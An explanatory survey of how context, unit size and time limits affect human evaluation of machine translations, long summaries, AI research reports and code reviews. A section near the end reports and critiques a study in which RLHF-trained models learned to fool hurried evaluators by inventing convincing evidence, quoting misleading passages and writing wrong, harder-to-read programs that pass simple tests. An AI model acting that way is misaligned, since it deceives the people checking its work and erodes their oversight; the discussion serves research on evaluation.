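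Each evaluator received 55 articles and 120 sentences. In 5 of the articles and 16 of the sentences, the researchers had shuffled most of the words in one translation to catch anyone who wasn't reading. The evaluators missed only 1 of 40 shuffled articles and 5 of 128 shuffled sentences, so they were paying attention. The table covers the remaining items, except for the sentence judgments of four evaluators who had also read some of the articles the sentences came from.

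| Question | Shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 (50%) | 19 (9%) | 86 (41%) | .244 |
| Adequacy | Article | 74 (37%) | 22 (11%) | 104 (52%) | below .05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 (32%) | 36 (17%) | 106 (51%) | below .01 |
| Fluency | Article | 44 (22%) | 57 (29%) | 99 (50%) | below .001 |

The p-values exclude ties. On adequacy, raters preferred the human version in 86 of 189 untied judgments of sentences, a result that could easily be chance, and in 104 of 178 untied judgments of articles. On fluency, they preferred the human version even for single sentences, by 106 to 66. They chose the machine version less often when judging the fluency of whole articles, but this was because they called more ties, not because they chose the human version more often.

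### One app with three names

One of the articles, six sentences long, was about a new app called 微信挪车. The professional translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". An evaluator who sees only a sentence about "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, because that could well be the app's name. An evaluator who reads the whole article can see that the machine translation used three different names for the same app.

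An evaluator who reads Chinese can recognise "Twitter Move Car" as an error without seeing the rest of the document. Other errors can't be detected from a single sentence, even alongside the Chinese. For example, a machine translation of an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, contained the phrase "his family". The Chinese sentence has no pronoun, so a bilingual evaluator who sees only that sentence and doesn't recognise the name can't tell that "his" is wrong.

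Adding evaluators would not fix this. Nor would rating every sentence in the article, if different people rated them, because each sentence could still get a good mark, giving the article a good average. To notice the problem, one person would have to see at least two of the names and remember the first when reaching the second. Läubli and colleagues drew each set of 104 sentences from about 1,000, so a set had only about a 12% chance of including at least two of the six sentences from that article. Even then, those sentences would have appeared in random order among sentences from other articles.

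Läubli and colleagues also combined the evaluators' answers by majority vote. This made the preference between the human and machine translations clearer in every condition except sentence-level adequacy, where ties rose from 9% to 32% and the machine translation stayed slightly ahead, by 38% to 31%.

Agreement between evaluators was low, with $\kappa$ between 0.13 and 0.32. For adequacy, $\kappa$ was 0.14 for sentences and 0.13 for articles, so seeing the whole article changed which version evaluators preferred but did not make them agree more. They disagreed partly about when to call a tie. One adequacy evaluator called no ties on the 50 articles, while another called 15.

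### What else could explain the difference

The result for sentence adequacy rests on two evaluators, because the researchers had to discard the ratings from the other two. The remaining two preferred the machine translation on 50% of sentences but only 36% of articles, so a change of evaluators doesn't fully explain the shift. But the discarded pair had favoured the human version on sentences as well, by 98 to 76. If we include their ratings, the human version's share of untied adequacy judgments rises from 51% for sentences to 58% for articles, rather than from 46% to 58% as reported. The articles the discarded pair had read may have influenced their sentence ratings, so it's hard to say how large the effect of context was.

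Läubli and colleagues also assumed that the human version was better. If it wasn't, the sentence judgments might have been more accurate than the document judgments. A follow-up paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), supports the assumption. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences in context without knowing which were machine translations, and found errors in 118 of the machine-translated sentences and 81 of the human-translated ones.

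That check also suggests that context only partly explains the difference between the two kinds of judgment. Only 12 of the machine's sentences and 6 of the human translator's had errors in the category for context, such as wrong pronouns. More had wrong words (85 of the machine's and 51 of the human's), and 17 of the machine's sentences had words in the wrong order, compared with 1 of the human's. Some of the wrong words and names may be recognisable only in context, but an evaluator can see wrong word order in a single sentence. The people judging single sentences must therefore have overlooked some visible errors or thought them unimportant.

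The 2020 study also repeated the comparison with a second human translation, which a company had edited heavily to make the English fluent. This time the adequacy gap didn't widen with context. The machine's share rose from 34.6% with sentences to 41.0% with articles, and the human share from 46.6% to 50.0%. The edited translation left out words that mattered to the meaning in 62 of the 150 checked sentences, compared with 34 for the machine. An evaluator can spot such an omission by comparing one English sentence with the Chinese, so seeing the whole article helps less. On fluency, the second human translation won easily with both sentences and articles.

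The choice of texts mattered too. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) note that half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. In their experiment, five evaluators ranked the human translation significantly higher than the machine's when the text was originally Chinese, but not when it was originally English. The gap was also wider for the two professional translators than for the three language-technology researchers.

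Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's scores using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, and found that the human translations had scored significantly higher than the machine translations. The crowd workers had scored the sentences in isolation, so a better selection of sentences was enough to reveal a difference without more context. Läubli and colleagues had used only articles originally written in Chinese, so the original language of the text can't explain why their evaluators answered differently about sentences and articles.

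Judging whole articles yields fewer answers for the same amount of reading. An evaluator who reads about 400 sentences, in two versions each, can give 50 answers about articles or about 400 about single sentences. The answers about single sentences would be better for measuring ordinary errors such as wrong words, but they would not reveal that a translation uses three different names for the same app.

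### How to show people a document

In 2020, Läubli and colleagues recommended using professional translators, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. They also recommended testing both fluency and adequacy, and not editing human translations so heavily that they lose accuracy. WMT had adopted two of these practices in 2019, when it began to show document context and use only original texts. An English-to-Czech system had beaten the human translation under the old rules in 2018, but lost to it in 2019. The human translation led by 11–22% when people scored sentences alone, 24% when they scored sentences in context and 39% when they scored whole documents.

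WMT changed its evaluation interface again in 2020, and *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares the new design with the one from 2019. In 2019, evaluators scored the sentences of a document in order, one per screen, and could not go back. They then saw the whole document and scored it. In 2020, they saw the whole document on one scrolling page, with each sentence next to its translation, and could change their scores until they finished.

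Scoring 200 sentences took an average of 1 hour 51 minutes with the 2020 design, 68% longer than the previous 1 hour 6 minutes. The increase was 37% for documents of fewer than 10 sentences and 74% for those of more than 20. Evaluators also sped up more as they went through a document, taking 86 seconds over the first three sentences and 51 over the last three. Grundkiewicz and colleagues think this was because people had read ahead, but tiredness might also explain it. Evaluators went back and changed only 1.9% of sentence scores.

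It's less clear whether the extra time made the judgments more reliable. If we count two scores within 15 points of each other as agreeing, $\kappa$ rose from 0.28 to 0.33 for document scores but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for the average of a document's sentence scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which takes the size of each disagreement into account, fell for both kinds of score in the four languages tested in both years. The documents and translation systems also differed between the years, so the screens may not have caused any of these changes.

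Grundkiewicz and colleagues found signs of evaluator overload in the 2019 design. Agreement fell as documents got longer, but stopped falling once they were very long. The time people spent on the document score also stopped growing, at about 20 sentences. The researchers suspect that long, unbroken text with no alignment between source and translation discouraged people, who then gave safe scores, which would have kept agreement up.

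They also cite two studies from 2020 on how much context people need. Sheila Castilho, Maja Popović and Andy Way looked at several kinds of text and recommended showing people the whole document while they judge each sentence if the document is short, like a news article. In the other study, Castilho found that people agreed less about adequacy when they gave one score per document than when they scored sentences. It therefore makes sense to show people the document but have them judge its parts. How much of a novel or a long report to show is harder to decide, and context may not matter equally for every sentence. Kim (2025) argues in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* that it seldom alters what evaluators decide, which would fit the small number of context errors among the 150 checked sentences.

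### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT now asks people to judge longer segments within a document. For the 2025 evaluation, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues divided texts at paragraph breaks into segments of roughly 100 words (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). In most languages, evaluators saw several segments of a document at once, marked each error as minor or major, and then scored each segment from 0 to 100. Each task took about an hour.

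For two language pairs, evaluators used a more detailed system of error categories. To avoid tiring them, the organisers limited the documents for these pairs to the first 12 source sentences at most. They split stories into pieces of up to 12 sentences and treated each piece as a separate document. If a character's name changes between two pieces, an evaluator may again be unable to notice. The speech material had even less context, because each document was a single random clip of 30 to 50 seconds from a video.

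Programs did much of the selection. For news, speech and social media, a model predicted how hard each text would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest ones after removing garbled text by hand. They then chose the half of the whole test set on which the systems' translations differed most. This saves effort when ranking systems, since identical translations don't help to rank them. But it can leave out texts on which every system makes the same mistake, and scores on hard texts don't show how well a system handles ordinary ones.

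Machine translation has also improved greatly since the parity dispute. In 2025, even with document context, the human translation was in the top-ranked group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the other models in 14 of the 15.

WMT (2026) announced that evaluators at its November 2026 conference would see document context and compare several translations at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had tested such a method on translations from English into Japanese in *Contrastive ESA*. The evaluator reads the source document once and scores up to four translations of it side by side. The guidelines also ask evaluators to check that technical terms are consistent across the document, which would help them notice when a translation gives the same app three different names.

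| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Average difference between two people's scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators three translations at once, which took the least time and gave the closest agreement between evaluators. Most of the time saving came from the step from one translation to two. With four, evaluators slowed down and agreed less, and only one of the six who gave a limit said they could handle that many. However, evaluators marked fewer errors with three translations than with one, and gave all ten versions higher average scores. They may have missed errors, or seeing the alternatives may have stopped them from marking acceptable wording as wrong. The researchers couldn't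 tell which, because they had no list of true errors to check against.

WMT also planned to use *dynamic sampling*, which means choosing what to evaluate next based on the scores collected so far. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists the conference's main findings paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) describe one way to sample dynamically in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. People first judge every system on the same texts, and then the systems with the highest scores get more of the remaining judgments. If a system's chance of being picked is proportional to one divided by its rank, the best of ten systems gets about 34% of these remaining judgments and the worst about 3%.

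If people judge the hardest texts first, a system with few judgments is scored mostly on hard texts and looks worse than it is. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating how hard each text is and predicting the missing scores. Their formula gives each text the same difficulty for every system, so it could still underrate a system that does unusually well on the texts for which its translations weren't judged.

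Many of the 2026 language pairs have no human reference translation. For the companion task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) describes the existing references as machine translations that people have edited or that a program has selected and checked. Evaluators can use these references to compare systems with one another, but not to repeat the 2018 comparison between a machine and a professional who translated from scratch.

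## Long summaries judged clause by clause and in part

Evaluators who saw a translation one sentence at a time couldn't tell that it gave the same app three names. People who evaluate summaries also choose between judging the whole and judging its parts, and they have to check every statement against a source that can run to thousands of words. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% reported no human evaluation of those summaries. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole, and only 6 had them judge smaller units such as sentences.

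Krishna and colleagues had the same 120 summaries scored both as a whole and clause by clause. Some summarized science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and others biomedical papers of about 3,100, and the summaries averaged just over 200 words. Evaluators judged only *faithfulness*, or whether the source states or clearly implies everything in the summary. Three people rated each whole summary, from 1 to 100 for stories and on a five-point scale for papers. For the clause scores, three people judged whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the percentage of clauses judged supported. They could see the full summary and the full source, so they judged each clause in context.

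The table shows how far apart the three evaluators' scores were, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Source | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

For the last row, the researchers stopped the models from copying six consecutive words from the paper. Clause scores helped less there, perhaps because reworded statements are harder to check.

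### How much comes from averaging

A smaller spread doesn't have to mean better judgment. Krishna and colleagues count two or three clauses in a 24-word summary, so a 227-word summary should have about 25. Suppose three evaluators read nothing and mark each clause as supported with a probability of 80%. A single answer then has a standard deviation of 40 points, but the average of 25 answers has a standard deviation of $40/\sqrt{25} = 8$ points. These evaluators' scores would be closer together than those of the people who read the stories and scored whole summaries, and about as close as those of the people who judged clauses.

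All three evaluators gave the same answer on 82% of clauses from stories and 74% from papers. Guessers who say yes 80% of the time would all agree on only 52%, so the evaluators weren't guessing. But averaging accounts for much of the low spread. When three people agree on 82% of clauses, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 24 points around the typical answer for that clause. Averaging over 25 clauses would reduce this to about 5 points if the disagreements were independent. The actual figure was 6.8 points, possibly because some evaluators were consistently stricter than others.

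It's impossible to say how much of the remaining improvement came from better judgment, because the two methods differed in more than the size of the unit. Different people gave the two kinds of score, and those who judged clauses also saw highlighted passages in the source. A score of 70 may also mean "a few errors" to one person and "barely acceptable" to another, whereas the percentage of supported clauses means the same to everyone. Nobody knew how many clauses were wrong, so the researchers couldn't compare the accuracy of the two methods.

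Averaging is still useful for comparing systems. Krishna and colleagues calculated how well automatic scores correlated with human ones on biomedical papers. The uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. These figures cover only the uncertainty from the choice of evaluators, and would be larger if they also covered the choice of summaries. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. The clause score treats all clauses as equally important, so misnaming a minor character lowers it as much as misnaming the murderer.

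In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or by the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The same physicians judged some answers as a whole and others by up to six randomly chosen sentences, which they saw in context. Judging sentences raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. The drop makes sense, since the relevance of a sentence often depends on the rest of the answer.

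Averaging can't explain the rise for correctness, because the 0.90 measures agreement about individual sentences. But the physicians considered nearly everything correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, and the coefficient that Bologna and colleagues used doesn't correct for this. Two people who each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct would have an agreement of about 0.91.

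Their results give better evidence that the unit can change the ratings. The physicians gave the doctors' answers an average correctness score of 0.78 when judging whole answers, but 0.99 when judging sentence by sentence. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that people mistook length for quality when they judged whole answers. The physicians may also have marked the short answers down for omissions, which they couldn't do when judging a single sentence.

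### Judging a random half

Judging every clause takes a lot of time, so Krishna and colleagues worked out what would have happened if each evaluator had judged only a random selection. They compared the resulting ranking of summaries with the full one using *Kendall's tau*. If $C$ pairs of summaries are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then, leaving out ties,

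$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} .$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. With half of the clauses, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so 89% to 94% of pairs kept their order.

These figures are inflated because the half is part of the full set it is compared with. Even if every answer were a coin toss, scores from half of the answers would have a tau of about 0.5 with scores from all of them. A harder test would compare one group's half with another group's full set.

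Judging half of the clauses also increased the spread between evaluators by 30% to 40%. Some of this spread comes from sampling rather than disagreement, because each evaluator got a different random half. If a summary has 4 errors in 24 clauses, one evaluator may draw 1 of them and score it 92%, while another draws 3 and scores it 75%. On stories, clause scores still had less spread than whole-summary scores at every fraction tested, but on biomedical papers they had more once evaluators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer. For a summary with about 21 clauses, 30% is only six, so changing one answer moves the score by 17 points.

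Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, although the three were again part of the six. Judging six sentences took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for the whole answer, so judging three should take about as long as judging the whole answer.

A random half works much less well for finding rare errors. Suppose a summary contains $k$ errors, each evaluator judges a fraction $f$ of the clauses, and everyone recognizes an error on seeing it. One evaluator misses all of the errors with a probability of about

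$$(1-f)^k .$$

An evaluator who judges a random half of a summary's clauses misses a single error half the time. She misses all three of three errors about one time in eight, or 11% of the time in a 24-clause summary, where the figure is slightly lower because she draws clauses without replacement. Three evaluators with separately drawn halves all miss a single error one time in eight, compared with half the time if they share the same half. If each judged only a separately drawn tenth of the clauses, all three would miss it 73% of the time.

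Evaluators also miss some errors in the clauses they judge. If each evaluator recognizes 90% of the errors in those clauses, three evaluators with independently drawn halves of a summary will all miss a given error about one time in six. It may be better to give two evaluators complementary halves, which would cover every clause with the same number of judgments as one full evaluation, although no clause would get a second opinion.

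Judging a random half of each summary's clauses gives a fair estimate of the average error rate across many summaries, but it can't show that a particular summary is free of errors. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial judging may fail when errors are rare, but they didn't consider this a problem for the systems of the time, which made many errors.

### Highlighted passages in the source

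Evaluators can also save time by having a program highlight the source passages that seem to match a clause. The program acts as a selector, like the language model that picked out the relevant moments in the long-video study. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses of story summaries, by swapping a name or adding a negation, and left another 50 unchanged. People judged these clauses with no highlights, with highlights from the best program the researchers had found, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

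| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement ($\kappa$) | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

Highlights made people faster only on the first few clauses of a summary. After that, people knew the story well enough to find things themselves. Accuracy was already 93%, so highlights could not improve it much. The researchers hired only people who did well at spotting this kind of planted error, so highlights might help less skilled evaluators more.

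The researchers also asked five people who had judged clauses in the main experiment about the highlights. Three said they had needed to read the whole source, and the other two said the highlights were sometimes enough for stories. Almost all also searched the text for keywords. Highlights helped most when a clause was correct and worded much like the source. They helped less with false clauses, because one passage can show that a clause is supported, but an evaluator has to search the whole source to be confident that nothing supports it.

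### Books summarized in layers

Reading the whole source is a much bigger burden when the source is a book. The evaluators who worked for Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, needed over 12 hours on average to read one. The researchers, who were at OpenAI, wanted to train the language model GPT-3 to summarize novels without making people read a novel for every judgment. They divided the task as follows:

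1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage.
2. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarized the result.
3. The model went on summarizing its own summaries until one covered the whole book, usually after four rounds in total.

People compared alternative summaries from any round. They judged each one only against the text the model had been given, which was a passage from the book in the first round and a set of lower-level summaries in later rounds. They could also see summaries of earlier parts of the book. Reading a whole book and writing a summary took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

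The short passages caused errors because they lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the passage doesn't, and the model wrote that he proposed marriage. An evaluator who sees only the passage has little reason to mark this as an error.

In the next round, the evaluator no longer sees the passage. Her source is now the summary that mentions marriage, so she should mark a higher-level summary as accurate if it repeats the mistake and as wrong if it says "dance". Suppose that 95% of the statements in each round are faithful to the text being summarized, and that later rounds never correct an earlier mistake. After four rounds, only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the statements are faithful to the book, even though the evaluators correctly report 95% every time.

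Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries on 40 popular books from 2020, with two people reading each book in full. The ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the smaller tasks, which the researchers attribute to errors building up from round to round. The best model's summaries were much worse than human ones on average, but some scored as well, with over 5% getting 6 out of 7. Evaluators also agreed less when the lower-level summaries they worked from were less coherent.

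Errors of omission build up too. A novelist may show a growing resentment through small details in many chapters, each too minor to include in a summary of its own passage. Evaluators would be right to approve each summary, but the summary of the whole book would omit the theme. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original text when judging higher-level summaries, which could have caught some of these problems. They decided against it because their models couldn't process enough text and it would have made the evaluators' work harder.

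### Readers who already knew the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided the reading time by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. Fourteen readers judged summaries of 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024, too recent for the models to have learned much about them in training. For each book, one reader checked summaries from five models. GPT-4 had split all the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labelled each claim and quoted evidence from the book where possible. The work took about 11 hours per book and cost $5,200 in total.

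Half of the 205 false claims the researchers analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. For example, one summary said that a character stirred up tensions with a palace server, but the reader explained that he was only being protective of someone else. An evaluator shown only one highlighted passage would struggle to refute such a claim. Readers also rejected claims about a whole book, such as one that described a largely linear story as non-linear.

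Even these readers couldn't report every problem claim by claim, because a summary can leave out the book's central event even when all its claims are true. In comments on whole summaries, they complained about omissions in 52% of those by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, and in 65% to 85% of those by each of the other models. They also found events in the wrong order and, especially with Claude 3 Opus, too much emphasis on the ending.

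By then, the best model made so few errors that judging only a random half of a summary's claims was risky. Readers marked 2.1% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as false and another 6.7% as only partly supported. With about 23 claims per summary, there was roughly one false claim for every two summaries, and an evaluator who judged a random half of the claims would, on average, miss half of the false ones.

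### Research reports with hundreds of claims

AI systems now search the web and write long reports with citations, but human evaluation hasn't kept up. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined language-technology papers in which a model writes long texts. At the EMNLP conference, the share of these papers with human evaluation fell from about 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. In a sample of 284 papers with human evaluation, studies typically used three evaluators, and only about half of the papers with more than one evaluator reported how much they agreed. None of the 284 had calculated in advance how many judgments it would need.

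People who judge whole reports often disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked computer science reports in groups of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes per group. Two experts gave the same answer about a pair of reports only 55% of the time. Pairwise agreement was 68% in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and 79% in *DEER* (2025), but these figures aren't directly comparable. Hwang and colleagues counted a tie called by only one of the experts as a disagreement, and they found lower agreement when the systems were similar in quality.

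Some projects report results in ways that hide disagreement between evaluators. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had three PhD-level evaluators rate each of 72 reports and used their average rating as the reference. For some of its comparisons, *DeepResearch Bench* left out tasks on which the evaluators' ratings were inconsistent. The remaining tasks are probably easier to judge, so results on them may not apply to the omitted ones.

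Hwang and colleagues' experts took 90 minutes per group to judge separate qualities. To check the citations, each expert picked five to eight central claims from a report, and an AI judge picked its own. The experts and the AI judge agreed on 50% to 63% of comparisons. When both judged the same claims in a follow-up, agreement rose to 69% on whether the claims had enough support and 75% on whether the cited sources were relevant. Some of the apparent disagreement had therefore come from looking at different parts of the report.

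Judging single claims doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news reached an agreement coefficient of only 0.39. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking one can take hours, so the researchers selected 40 per report, favouring those that were important and likely to be wrong. False claims may therefore be more common in the selection than in the whole report.

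The claims included 143 hidden tests, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right, but would have got 84% by rejecting every claim. They must have misjudged at least 33 of the planted errors. They had the full report and could search the literature, so a lack of context in the segment can't explain these mistakes.

The researchers then showed the specialists an AI agent's verdict and reasons wherever the two disagreed, and accuracy rose to 80%. The specialists changed their minds on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and the agent had got right. They kept their answers on 19 of the 23 claims where only the agent was wrong. They corrected none of their answers on the 16 claims that both had got wrong. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. The specialists rechecked the same claims in each round, so some of the improvement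 may have come from the extra time.

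## Evaluators who run out of time

An evaluator who has to decide before she can read everything may check only part of an answer and its source, even when she has both in full. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put evaluators in this position in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to find out whether a model trained to win approval would get better at its task or only at appearing correct.

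### Three minutes for a long passage

In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluator was given the passage, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students.

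In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs. Evaluators in both tasks had passed a trial round and earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers knew which outputs were right because groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the answers about the passages, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

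The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small ones from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers first trained them to imitate existing solutions, then used reinforcement learning. For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one fitted to judgments of arguments in this task and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, the researchers gave a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because in a pilot the students had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all simple.

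Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training on 250 questions or problems per task, without knowing which outputs were which. Their judgments changed even though the true correctness of the outputs barely did.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
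| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount. If correctness stayed constant, nearly all the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs. With the task-specific reward, errors rose much more than approval, so people must also have rejected more correct answers.

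The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the reinforcement learning as before it. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540). Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so they can't show how many errors it caused. Even before the training, evaluators got more than 40% of the questions wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong.

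### The part they had time to check

A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of it in three minutes, even if she spends no time on the argument. In effect, she judges from a sample of the passage, and the argument influences which sentences she looks for. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and sometimes quoted real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer.

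The programming task shows more clearly how far such a sample can be from random. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all four of the evaluator's. It would have passed four randomly drawn tests about 0.5% of the time ($0.268^4$). People tend to try small, simple inputs, and the training had rewarded programs for handling those. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people depended more on their tests.

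### A reward model that never saw the passage

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after going through the code. They found that the reward models weren't given the passage when scoring answers, so the models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. The original paper's main text doesn't mention this, though a table in its appendix shows that the passage wasn't among the reward models' inputs.

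The language model itself was trained on only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. A model trained on such passages can hardly learn to be right more often. In their own rerun, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

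They then repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1), and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but doesn't fully explain why its accuracy originally fell.

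*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the criticism, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

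This is a reasonable defence of a reward model with too little information, although three minutes with a passage is better than none. It doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that answers the questions. Nobody has rerun the human part of the study, and the critics don't dispute its measurements. The question-answering results therefore show that a model trained against a judge who can't check its answers can become better at fooling hurried people. They provide little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

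The programming result is more credible. Chandna and colleagues found that around a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and that the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. In a test on 160 items, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less with these models than with those trained on the flawed rewards.

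### The same mistake in small and large code changes

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) varied the amount of material in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, an experiment on code review, in which developers read each other's changes to look for mistakes. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small change of 31 lines and then two large ones of 233 and 490 lines, with no time limit.

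The researchers had planted the same kind of mistake, two values passed in the wrong order, in both the small change and one of the large ones. A reader can notice it only by comparing two places in the code. In the small change, 76% of the developers found it. The large change contained two such mistakes, and 38% of the developers found one and 32% found the other.

Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have contributed. It probably wasn't the main cause, because detection was just as poor among people who reviewed the large change right after the small one. The planted mistakes also differed between the two changes, and those in the large one may have been harder to spot for reasons other than its size.

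Finding mistakes that require combining several parts of the code seems to depend on memory. People who did better on a memory test found more of these mistakes (a rank correlation of 0.24), but they were no better at finding others. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, since a reader has to remember the first part of the code when she reaches the second.

The position of a mistake can also matter. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, had 106 developers review five short files with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the two files for half of the developers. For one bug, an unchecked borderline case, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 60% of developers found it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. For the other bug, a missing command that let the program run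 on into the next case, position made no difference. Developers also spent less time looking at the last file.

A five-file change is small, and the effect could be larger in bigger changes, but the evidence on those is correlational. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 sets of changes from 182 software projects. Each additional file was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment, so the odds would be about 60% lower with fifteen files than with five. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files shown first and 61.5% of those shown thirtieth.

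The second difference is small and may not be due to tired reviewers. Review tools sort files alphabetically, so files in different positions may contain different kinds of code. Rahman and colleagues also found that risk was lowest in changes of around ten files and higher in very small and very large ones. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Files with more comments were no less likely to need fixing later, so the number of comments is a poor measure of whether reviewers caught the bugs.

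Many programmers follow a rule of reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The rule comes from a study by Smart Bear, which sells review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines, but it openly leaves out the statistical methods and controls. Reviewers may have missed more in large changes, but large changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for instance when they mostly move existing code. Baum and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they knew where the mistakes were.

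### Tired evaluators

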